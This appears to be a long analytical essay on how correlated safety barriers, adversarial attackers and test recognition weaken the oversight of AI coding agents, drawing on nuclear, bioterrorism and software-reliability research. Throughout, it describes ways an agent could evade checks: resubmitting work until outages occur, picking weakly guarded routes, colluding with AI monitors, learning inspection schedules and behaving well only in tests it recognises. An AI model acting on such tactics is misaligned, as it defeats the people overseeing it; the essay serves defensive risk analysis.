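An agent might learn about outages from a status page, a staff calendar or the speed of approvals. But it may not need to know about them. An agent that resubmits rejected work every day will succeed on the first day that nothing rejects it.

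Varnado and Whitehead's method for nuclear plants removes maintenance outages from the sabotage tree. This is reasonable if the attacker can't see the maintenance schedule, but a coding agent may have access to the company's calendar.

In this example, the company could stop every error by barring the agent from the emergency route on the two days a year when both barriers are down. An engineer could write any urgent fixes on those days. Hiding the outages from the agent would be less reliable, because it could infer them from its results. The company should also check the outage logs to see whether the outages are unrelated, because the two averages don't show how often they overlap. If the tests were down every time review was down, both barriers would be down 18 days a year.

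### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Barriers can also share mistakes when nobody is trying to exploit them. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority's answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

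Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students worked separately, using the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

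About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove individual mistakes and leave the shared ones. If testing does have that effect, and a company places barriers in a row, the errors that get past each barrier would be harder for the next one to catch.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one small program. They conclude that the combination of versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

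### AI models that make the same mistakes

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometry error, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

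Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in threes, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. They regard this as strong evidence for the approach, but the averages overstate the benefit because a single bad program, which any two good programs can outvote, caused more than half of all the individual failures. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. Voting protects well against one unusual program but does little about a mistake that two of the three share.

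Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. On average, 66% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. For extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, 72% did.

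When five programs voted, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent. When all five came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. A company that makes a reviewer by giving the coding agent's model new instructions should therefore not expect the reviewer's errors to be very independent of the agent's, although the study tested models on writing code, not reviewing it.

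Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. An analyst who only compares lists of failed tests could easily mistake the different patterns for different faults.

Their baseline assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard, so some of the overlap may only reflect difficult tests. This matters little to a barrier analyst, since a harmful change still goes live if every barrier misses it because it is hard to detect. A bigger limitation is that they didn't test the largest models. They found that stronger models failed less like the others, but according to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Because these findings conflict, a company can't assume that a more capable model will fail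 more independently of the others.

### Alignment techniques with common weaknesses

Developers also combine several techniques when they train an AI system to behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out how much the protection this gives depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

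Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions include deceptive alignment early in training, a sudden jump in capability, and collusion between AI systems. Three of the techniques are cheap enough for developers to adopt easily:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs
- the same method with an AI system doing the rating
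- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

They judge AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation to be vulnerable to the same six conditions. RLHF is vulnerable to all of these except collusion, which it avoids only because no AI system does the rating. All three techniques could fail against a deceptively aligned model, so combining them may give little more protection against deception than using one.

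They are more hopeful about combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model. The only condition that clearly makes both fail is that the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai reached these assessments by reasoning rather than measurement, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is useful for choosing which combinations to test, but it doesn't quantify the risk, and a shared weakness in their table doesn't give a value for β. Treating the conditions separately may also make debate look better than it is. They credit debate with exposing deception but list collusion as one of its weaknesses, and a deceptive system may well collude too.

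### Guards who might be insiders

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that an extra barrier can even do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire, partly because any guard might be working with the attackers.

If one guard in 100 would help an attacker, a team of 10 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a team of 30 has about a 26% chance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. In a simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, hiring more guards improved security at first but then reduced it, because the organisation's ability to supervise them didn't grow.

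Sagan's other two concerns, as Norman summarises them, are that people check less carefully when they know others will check too, and that they take more risks when they feel protected. Norman suspects that the first contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. Switches installed upside down apparently caused the crash.

A backup can fail in a way that looks like the disaster it is meant to detect. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying over its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have mistaken the accident for a nuclear attack.

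Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also deal better with insiders. It has enough people to require two guards wherever one alone could cause a catastrophe, and a single traitor matters less among 20 defenders than among five.

Bunn also showed how much Sagan's illustrations depended on assumptions. In one, each extra guard took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a team of six was useless. When Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, larger teams did much better and never became useless. Neither had data on which assumption was more accurate. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both of them realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

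### One AI system supervising another

Suppose a company adds a barrier by having an AI monitor read the coding agent's changes before the human reviewer does. The reviewer misses 5% of errors and the monitor misses 20%, so if their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time.

The reviewer may start to trust the monitor and read less carefully. If the reviewer's miss rate doubles to 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.02, which is still better than having no monitor. But if the agent finds a kind of harmful change that the monitor always passes, the reviewer misses a tenth of those changes, twice as many as before the company added the monitor. At this reviewer miss rate, the monitor has to catch at least half of the harmful changes for the two together to miss no more than the reviewer originally missed alone.

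The monitor could fail in this way because it shares the agent's blind spots, favours the agent's work or cooperates with the agent. Ghanem cites studies in which models judging text preferred their own output or that of similar models. Deliberate cooperation between an agent and its monitor is harder to assess, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AI systems can cooperate without permission.

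AI supervision can also work well. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But those cheats broke an explicit rule, and the agents weren't trying to persuade the reviewer.

Two precautions follow from the debate about guards. The company should let the monitor block changes but not approve or edit them, so an agent that persuades the monitor to cooperate gains no new permissions. The reviewer should also reach a judgement before seeing the monitor's verdict. Ghanem cites research in which this order reduced people's reliance on a machine's answer.

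### Diverse layers still help

Correlated barriers are usually better than a single barrier. Even if a tenth of their failures are shared, two barriers that each miss 5% of errors together let through only about a seventh as many as one would. Nogueira and colleagues got considerably better voting results when the programs came from different models, and their least similar pair of models achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions.

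Their best pair of strong models was still slightly less reliable than the better model alone (0.97 against 0.98). That is a problem with voting, where bad programs can outvote a good one. Barriers in a row don't have it, because any one of them can stop a change. A mediocre extra barrier takes time and raises false alarms, but it won't let more errors through unless it makes people careless or gives the hazard something new to exploit.

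The most useful second barrier is often of a different kind from the first. Ghanem points out that a conventional program for checking memory errors doesn't share a language model's tendencies. But it covers only the faults its designers had in mind, and it can't detect when the specification itself requires something harmful.

### Checking a pair of barriers

An analyst can go through the barriers two at a time and ask what each pair shares.

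| Shared | Question | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do both rely on the same specification, examples or logs? | Have someone other than the agent check the specification and write some of the tests |
| Model | Do both use the same AI model, or models built from a common one? | Replace one with a different model, a conventional program or a person |
| Operator | Can one person, account or supplier disable both? | Separate the accounts and compare the outage logs |
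| Visibility to the hazard | Can the hazard find out when both are weak or what both overlook? | Block changes when both are down and restrict what the hazard can see |

Different suppliers can use the same model, since, as Ghanem notes, two formally independent organisations can both license it. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before the code also shares data with the agent.

If the answer to every question is no, the analyst can multiply the miss rates, preferably with a small β as a margin. If the barriers share data, a model or an operator but the hazard can't exploit this, the analyst should estimate β, or use the smaller of the two miss rates as an upper limit on the chance that both barriers miss. If the hazard can see both barriers and choose when or how to act, the analyst should count them as one barrier and use its miss rate when it is weakest.

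If errors are common enough, the company can measure the overlap. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. Suppose the AI monitor misses 10 of 200 errors that engineers planted but 40 of 200 that the coding agent made. The ratio is 4, so multiplying the agent's error rate by the monitor's miss rate on planted errors would understate the risk by a factor of four.

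If two barriers each miss 5% of errors, the company could test them by sending 1,000 known errors through both. It should expect two or three joint misses if the barriers are independent and about seven if they share a tenth of their failures. Seven joint misses would be a good reason to stop multiplying the two miss rates together. But this test can't support claims of extreme reliability. A company that calculates a rate of one failure in a billion by multiplying has no practical way to check it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

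## Choosing defences when the attacker's plans are unknown

Even a company that knows how often its barriers fail, separately and together, has to decide which of them to improve. Past events are a reasonable guide to where to spend the money if the hazard is passive, but an adaptive hazard may respond to the company's choice once it is made. Risk analysts argued about this problem for years after the US government calculated the risk of bioterrorism with a method built for nuclear reactors.

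### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006, on White House orders. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) explains the method. DHS considered 28 biological agents, such as anthrax. For each one, an event tree followed an attack through 17 stages, from the terrorists' first attempt to the moment the authorities detect a release.

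In 12 of these stages, the terrorists decide the outcome, such as which of eight kinds of target to attack. In the other five, the authorities may intercept or detect the attack. The tree treated all 17 as random events, with probabilities supplied by experts. Because the experts were unsure, the software drew each probability from a range and repeated the calculation 500 times for each agent. The main result was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths.

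The method descends from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which couldn't fully cover sabotage.

At DHS's request, a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008). Its main objection was that terrorists, unlike storms and failing reactor parts, watch what the defender does and respond to it. The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. Among its other complaints was that DHS had published each agent's share of the total risk without the total, so readers couldn't tell how many deaths a share stood for. Committee members repeated their criticisms in a journal commentary, Parnell, Borio and colleagues' *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

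### How fixed probabilities favour the wrong defence

An invented example shows why the main objection matters. A defender can use only one of two defences, X or Y, and an attacker can carry out one of two attacks. Of past attacks, 20% were of the first kind and 80% of the second.

| Defence | Loss from attack 1 | Loss from attack 2 | Expected loss if the old shares hold | Loss if the attacker sees the defence |
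|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 | 26 | 90 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the attack probabilities are fixed, X looks much better because it is strong against the usual attack, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26. But an attacker who sees X will switch to the other attack and cause a loss of 90, whereas no attack can cause a loss of more than 40 against Y.

Even if the chance of attack 1 was 0.2 before the defender bought X, X is the better choice only if that chance stays below 0.375 afterwards.

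### Three ways to model the attacker's choice

The committee proposed three replacements for the event tree, and thought that some combination of them would probably work better than any one alone.

One was a decision tree drawn from the terrorists' point of view. The analyst keeps probabilities for things the terrorists can't control, such as whether the police intercept them. The analyst then works backwards from the end of the tree and, wherever the terrorists have a choice, assumes they take the branch with the highest expected damage. DHS could have converted its existing tree to this form without starting again.

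Another was an optimisation model, which Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, set out in an appendix to the committee's report. It has three moves. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investments have made available. The defender wants to find

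min over defences, max over attacks, min over responses, of (damage − damage prevented by the response)

In their numerical example, a defender with a budget of 3 does best to buy a defence that leaves damage of 6, 8 and 7 from three possible attacks. It also makes two responses possible. The first takes 1 off the damage from attacks 2 and 3, while the second takes 2 off attack 2 and does nothing about attack 3. If the defender divides its effort equally between the responses, the damage is

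attack 2: 8 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 6.5

attack 3: 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 6.5

Attack 1 still causes 6, so the worst the attacker can do is 6.5. Without the responses, it would be 8. In the solution, the attacker chooses attacks 2 and 3 with equal probability. The calculation produces these probabilities, so experts don't have to supply them.

This model assumes the defender can't tell which attack is under way. If the defender could tell, it would use the second response against attack 2 and the first against attack 3, and no attack would cause more than 6. A company could use the same method to work out what it would gain from a monitor that shows which route an AI agent is using, provided the agent can't mislead the monitor.

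The committee's third proposal used game theory. Nobody knows exactly how much damage each attack would do, so the analyst generates many random versions of the game, solves each one, and counts how often each defence comes out best. The counts show when two defences are nearly tied, which a single calculation would not. The committee didn't know whether the method could handle problems of a realistic size.

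Game theory is also useful where defenders depend on one another. In 1988, terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb at Malta, where security was light. Staff at Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag because they assumed that staff at Malta had, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. A reviewer who reads less carefully because they trust an AI monitor creates a similar weakness.

### DHS defends expert probabilities

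Responding to the committee's draft, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they make decisions. It added that one of the committee's members had defended this idea at a meeting. DHS also pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. That last point is weak, because two analyses by the same department can agree without either predicting terrorists' behaviour well.

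DHS's criticism of the alternatives was more convincing. The decision tree and the optimisation model both assume that terrorists know, early in a long and technical project, which choices will eventually kill the most people. The US government had spent years modelling this and still couldn't always predict it. A realistic model would use the consequences that the terrorists expect, but DHS had no data on those.

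Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, developed the defence further. Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS. They start from a common formula,

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

and argue that experts can estimate the first term for the defences that exist now, then estimate it again when the defences change. In their view there is "no fundamental difference" between this and making a probability depend on the known condition of a machine. They also defend the use of numbers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and it later emerged that the authors of that phrase had odds in mind that ranged from 20% to 80%.

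This reply deals with the choice between X and Y if the analyst asks experts, before the defender buys either, how likely each attack would be after each purchase. Experts who are asked, "How likely is attack 1 if we buy X?" may well say that it is very likely. If they only estimate the probabilities under today's defences, they will reassess them after the defender has spent the money.

Ezell and colleagues concede that it is "next to impossible" to know whether an adversary has noticed a new defence or is adjusting to it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the revised risk alongside the old one. This discloses the uncertainty, but it leaves decision makers with two risk figures for the same defence, 26 and 90, and no way to choose between them.

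### Attackers who do research first

Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that analysts may get the probabilities wrong even if the attacker never sees the defences. Brown had served on the committee and helped write the optimisation model, so both sides in this dispute were defending their own work.

In the main example, an attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on defending against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or defend less heavily against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

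If the attacker knows only what the defender knows, the attacker will choose B. Defending against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives in expectation, and splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise, the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Defending against B saves 540,000 lives, as before, but splitting the defence saves

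0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

so the defender should split. Nothing about the plans or the defences has changed, only what the attacker can learn before choosing.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and chooses A if both would work. The table shows the expected deaths in each case.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend against A | Defend against B | Split the defence |
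|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

By the paper's own figures, an attacker who can research both plans is more likely to carry out a successful attack than one who can't do research. The attacker who can't do research always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. The attacker who can research both plans sometimes learns that neither will work and gives up, so the chance of an attack falls to 72%, but all these attacks succeed. The paper nevertheless concludes that this case carries the lowest risk, and that better information for attackers may reduce threats, because the attacker sometimes gives up.

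Research usually takes an AI agent little effort. An agent with a copy of the company's test software can try a change privately before submitting it. A hostile user can practise on a similar model at home. A company that estimates the agent's chance of success from the agent's first attempts is using the top row of the table, though another row may be more accurate.

Ezell objected that analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. Both replies are correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the method goes wrong in practice. Brown and Cox also calculate attack probabilities themselves without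 difficulty once they specify what the attacker can research. The remaining disagreement is about whether the defender's experts can find out what the attacker can learn.

### Records that hide the weaker barrier

Good records don't always solve the problem either. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, elite teams carried out most of the past type A attacks, and ordinary members carried out most of the type B attacks. The attacker knows this, but the defender knows only that 46% of type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of type B attacks. These rates make strengthening the defences against A seem right, though the difference may partly reflect the skill of the attackers rather than the type of attack.

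| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For either group, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A, so if the defender strengthens its defences against A and the attackers move to B, their success rate roughly doubles.

A company could make this mistake by pooling incident records from several AI models. If its most capable agent worked mainly on the payments system and a weaker one on the website, the payments system's barriers would look worse than they are. The company should at least separate the records by model before deciding which barriers need work.

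The success rate in the risk formula also depends on the attacker's patience, as with the agent that waits for an outage. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker who strikes on the first day when it exceeds 0.5 will wait about two days and succeed 75% of the time. One who holds out for 0.9 will wait about ten days and succeed 95% of the time. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore has no single value unless the analyst specifies how patient the attacker is.

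### Estimates that change the attacker's behaviour

A risk estimate can also become false because the attacker has read it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker obtains the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. The attacker carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening, whichever attacks they are.

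An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the attacker has no idea which attack would work, so it tries the one that the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. The experts will look very accurate, but a random ranking would have looked just as accurate if the attacker had copied it.

A barrier analysis can show an AI system which defences are weakest. If the analysis gives the emergency route's miss rate as 50 times that of the ordinary route, a coding agent that reads it learns which route is more likely to let a harmful change through. The analysis might be correct when it is written, when few harmful changes take the emergency route, but wrong after the agent has read it. An agent might find the document in the company's shared files, and a later model might learn about it in training if the company has published it.

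### What to keep secret

Brown, Carlyle and Wood suggest keeping a defence secret only if the secret would change the attacker's choice, rather than hiding the whole analysis. If a defence reduces the damage from every attack by the same percentage, the most damaging attack remains the same, so hiding the defence gains nothing. The defender should advertise it, since it may deter some attackers.

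Concealing a defence can reduce losses if the defence changes which attack is best. Suppose that two routes would cause losses of 100 and 80, and that a recovery system cuts the first loss to 30. An attacker who doesn't know about the system takes the first route and causes a loss of 30, while one who does know takes the second and causes a loss of 80. Brown and colleagues conjecture that such a capability is worth concealing, but warn that the effect of any secrecy policy is extremely hard to predict.

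Before publishing a barrier analysis, a company can recalculate the risk on the assumption that the AI system has read it. With defence Y, the risk is 40 either way, so publication doesn't increase it. With defence X, the risk rises from 26 to 90. The company could withhold the analysis, but it would be safer to reconsider X, because an agent may discover the weak route by trial and error or learn of it from another agent. X would then fail even if the analysis had stayed secret.

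Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. DHS complained that the committee had misunderstood the assessment, and that the peer reviewers of the committee's report couldn't have noticed because the assessment was classified. Banks (2008), a member of the committee, wrote that the committee had been waiting more than five months for DHS to approve the report's release.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of barriers, the method and the overall conclusions, and to give the details only to trusted reviewers. Details that would help an agent choose a route or a time to attack most need protection, such as the miss rate on each route and the times when a barrier is down. The company should store these where its agents cannot access them. This restriction should also cover any AI system that helps write the analysis, unless the company has good reason to trust that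 system.

### Choosing without a single set of probabilities

If the defender can't know what the attacker has learned, Brown and Cox recommend that it list all the sets of attack probabilities consistent with what it does know, rather than look for one correct set. It should then choose the defence whose worst expected loss over that list is smallest. Brown and Cox call the list an uncertainty set, and analysts call the method robust optimisation.

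In the example with plans A and B, each row of the table gives a different set of probabilities. In the worst row for each option, defending against A results in 612,000 deaths, defending against B in 342,000 and splitting the defence in 144,000. Splitting is therefore the robust choice, and the defender can make it without knowing which row is true.

A wider uncertainty set leads to a more cautious choice. With defence X, the expected loss is 10 + 80q, where q is the probability of attack 1. If the defender is confident that q lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the worst-case expected loss is 34 and X is better than Y. If q could be as high as 0.5, the worst case is 50 and Y is better. Somebody still has to judge what range is plausible, and an overconfident expert can set too narrow a range just as easily as get a single number wrong.

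### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis tries to keep the experts' knowledge without treating the attacker as a random event. The defender works through the attacker's decision as the attacker would, using probabilities for whatever it doesn't know about the attacker:

1. For each defence under consideration, write down the attacker's options and what the attacker might gain or lose from each.
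2. Assign probabilities to the attacker's possible goals, resources and beliefs.
3. Draw many attackers at random from these probabilities and work out what each would do.
4. Use the share of attackers who choose each option as its probability, and pick the defence with the lowest expected loss.

A very small version is possible for X and Y. Let s be the probability that the attacker notices the defence and picks the more damaging attack. Otherwise, the attacks occur in the old proportions. The expected loss with X is then

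26 × (1 − s) + 90 × s = 26 + 64s

which is more than Y's 40 if s is above about 0.22. The method can also handle DHS's point that terrorists may misjudge the consequences. If an attacker who notices X still picks the wrong attack 30% of the time, the loss from such an attacker averages 66, and s has to be above 0.35 before Y is better.

The model now produces the attack probabilities, as the committee wanted, and takes the experts' knowledge as input, as DHS wanted. The method doesn't fully answer Brown and Cox, because the simulation leaves out anything the attacker knows that has never occurred to the defender.

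*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (Gil and Parra-Arnau, 2019) applies the method to a security agency that monitors websites for possible terrorists. The agency lacks the resources to investigate every profile, so it is considering software that flags suspicious ones. The method drops ordinary game theory's assumption that each side knows the other's goals and chances of success, which is unrealistic for a security agency and a terrorist. Its recommendations were generally more cautious about introducing the software than those from game theory, but they took much more computation. The comparison was theoretical and doesn't show which approach would catch more terrorists.

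### Random inspection

In Gil and Parra-Arnau's paper, an agency chooses what share of flagged profiles and what share of unflagged profiles to investigate. Checking some unflagged cases is sensible for AI monitoring too, because inspectors would otherwise never check an agent that has learned to avoid flags.

A defender with too few inspectors can gain a lot by being unpredictable. Suppose an agent has two routes to harm, the first causing a loss of 100 and the second a loss of 50. The company can inspect only one route each day, and inspection always stops the harm. If the company always inspects the first route, the agent uses the second and causes a loss of 50.

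Suppose the company instead chooses at random each day which route to inspect, picking the first with probability p. The expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) if the agent uses the first route and 50 × p if it uses the second. These are equal, at about 33, when p is two-thirds. Random inspection therefore cuts the company's worst expected loss from 50 to about 33 with no extra staff.

The agent may know that the company inspects the first route two-thirds of the time. It doesn't help, because both routes are equally good for the agent. But the company must keep each day's choice secret. If the agent can find it out in advance, it will always use the other route, and the average loss will be

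2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 100 ≈ 67

which is worse than if the company had always inspected the first route. Random inspection pays only if the chance of such a leak is below a half. The company should therefore choose at the last moment, with a random number generator that the agent can't read or influence.

Inspection helps less when inspectors miss some harmful changes. If they catch only 80%, the company should inspect the first route three-quarters of the time, which limits the worst expected loss to 40.

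The two-thirds rule also assumes a single attempt. If the agent keeps going until the company catches it and shuts it down, the expected loss is 50 by the first route and 100 by the second, which the company inspects less often. The company should then inspect the first route about 59% of the time, which makes the expected loss about 71 by either route.

Copies of an agent could also use both routes on the same day. The company should then go back to inspecting the first route every time, since it will lose 50 that way and an average of 67 with the random schedule. Terrorists rarely have this option. No group can afford to develop every major pathogen, and the committee's models relied on that, but an AI agent may be able to copy itself cheaply.

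### The cost of planning for the worst

Protecting against the worst possible attack takes resources even if the attacker turns out to be ignorant or doesn't exist. The committee acknowledged that this approach makes its optimisation model very conservative, but it was too quick to remark that this is what good management does.

In Brown and Cox's example, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending against B if the attacker can't do any useful research, but 36,000 fewer if the attacker can research B. A defender who thinks these are the only two possibilities should split only if the second has a probability above 0.625. The robust choice ignores this probability, so it could easily be the wrong choice on average. If the attacker might be able to research both plans, splitting looks much better, because it prevents 198,000 deaths in that case.

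Worst-case planning also can't show how much to spend. Suppose a company has X and could replace it with Y. Against an attacker who sees the defence, this would reduce the loss from 90 to 40. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the change is worth 0.5 a year, and if the chance is 20%, it is worth 10. Setting the budget therefore requires at least a rough probability of attack, which the committee had hoped to avoid asking experts for.

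DHS's objection is thus a good reason to limit worst-case planning, but not to use fixed probabilities. An analyst can restrict the worst case to attackers of a stated ability, as nuclear regulators do, and then show how much worse the protection would do if the hazard turned out to be passive. For Y, the difference is 14 (40 minus 26). Many managers would accept that to avoid a possible loss of 90, but they might not accept a difference of 60.

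A later committee was less hostile to probabilities. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists probabilistic risk assessment, game theory and adversarial risk analysis among the usable methods, and concludes that different methods suit different situations. This is much closer to the position of Ezell and colleagues, who had argued for using several approaches, than to that of the 2008 committee. The 2023 report supports them only in part, since it still calls finding the scenarios and estimating their probabilities major challenges. It also finds that adversarial risk analysis works best with a few well-understood opponents and would be hard to apply to opportunistic terrorists.

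The 2023 report adds that decision makers may get more from a comparison of options than from an absolute figure for risk. For example, if an attack is equally likely with defence X or defence Y, the defender can compare them without knowing how likely it is. The comparison is less simple if one defence also deters attackers.

### What is harder with AI

The 2008 committee had some evidence about what its adversary wanted. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual to support the assumption that the group wanted to do as much damage as possible. Nobody has such a document for a scheming AI system, and experiments have so far revealed little about any long-term goals one might have.

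Not knowing the attacker's goals is less of a problem for worst-case methods than for the others. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender will do at least as well as the calculation predicts. Y limits the loss to 40 whatever an AI system's goals are, as long as the analyst has listed the attacks and estimated the losses correctly. Adversarial risk analysis needs probabilities for the goals, and for a scheming system these would be little better than guesses.

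Expert opinion is also weaker evidence here. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies estimate how likely a risk is with the Delphi technique, which collects and combines experts' forecasts. The technique is a sensible way to gather opinions, but experts on AI risk lack the kind of records that intelligence analysts had of what terrorist groups had done. A company using the technique should ask the experts for a separate forecast under each defence it is considering, and ask what they think the AI system knows.

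It is also hard to tell what an AI system knows, so it is safer to assume that it knows anything it could have read or tested.

Unlike a government facing terrorists, the company can run its AI system thousands of times, change one defence at a time and record which route the system takes. These measurements could replace many of the experts' guesses, if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

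## Testing barriers when the system may recognise the test

Whether an AI system behaves the same way in tests as in real use matters most when the test results look good. A company learns something from any test that a barrier fails. But if the barrier never fails, the company wants to know how high its real miss rate could still be, and the usual calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use.

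### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a barrier has a miss rate of p and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.001. The true rate may be much lower, but a barrier with a higher one would very probably have failed at least once.

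An agent's own training can serve as a barrier. Suppose a company has trained its coding agent never to mark an ordinary change as urgent. The company then gives the agent 3,000 staged tasks in which breaking this rule would get the work live sooner, and the agent always obeys. If real work includes 10,000 such opportunities a year, the upper bound from these tests is about ten violations a year.

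Now suppose the agent recognises a share r of the staged tasks and behaves well in all of those. Only the other n(1 − r) tasks show what it does when it takes a situation for real, so the bound on misbehaviour in such situations is

3/(n(1 − r))

| Share of tests recognised (r) | Tests that count, out of 3,000 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.1 |
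| 0.999 | 3 | 1 (no information) |

The approximation is poor for three trials, but the exact bound of 0.63 is hardly more useful. If r is 0.99, the company would need 300,000 clean tests to bring the bound back to 0.001. It usually doesn't know r, so it can't tell how many tests it needs.

Even this is slightly optimistic, because it treats the unrecognised tests as a fair sample. The most tempting tasks probably also look the most staged, so the 300 that the agent does not recognise may be the less tempting ones.

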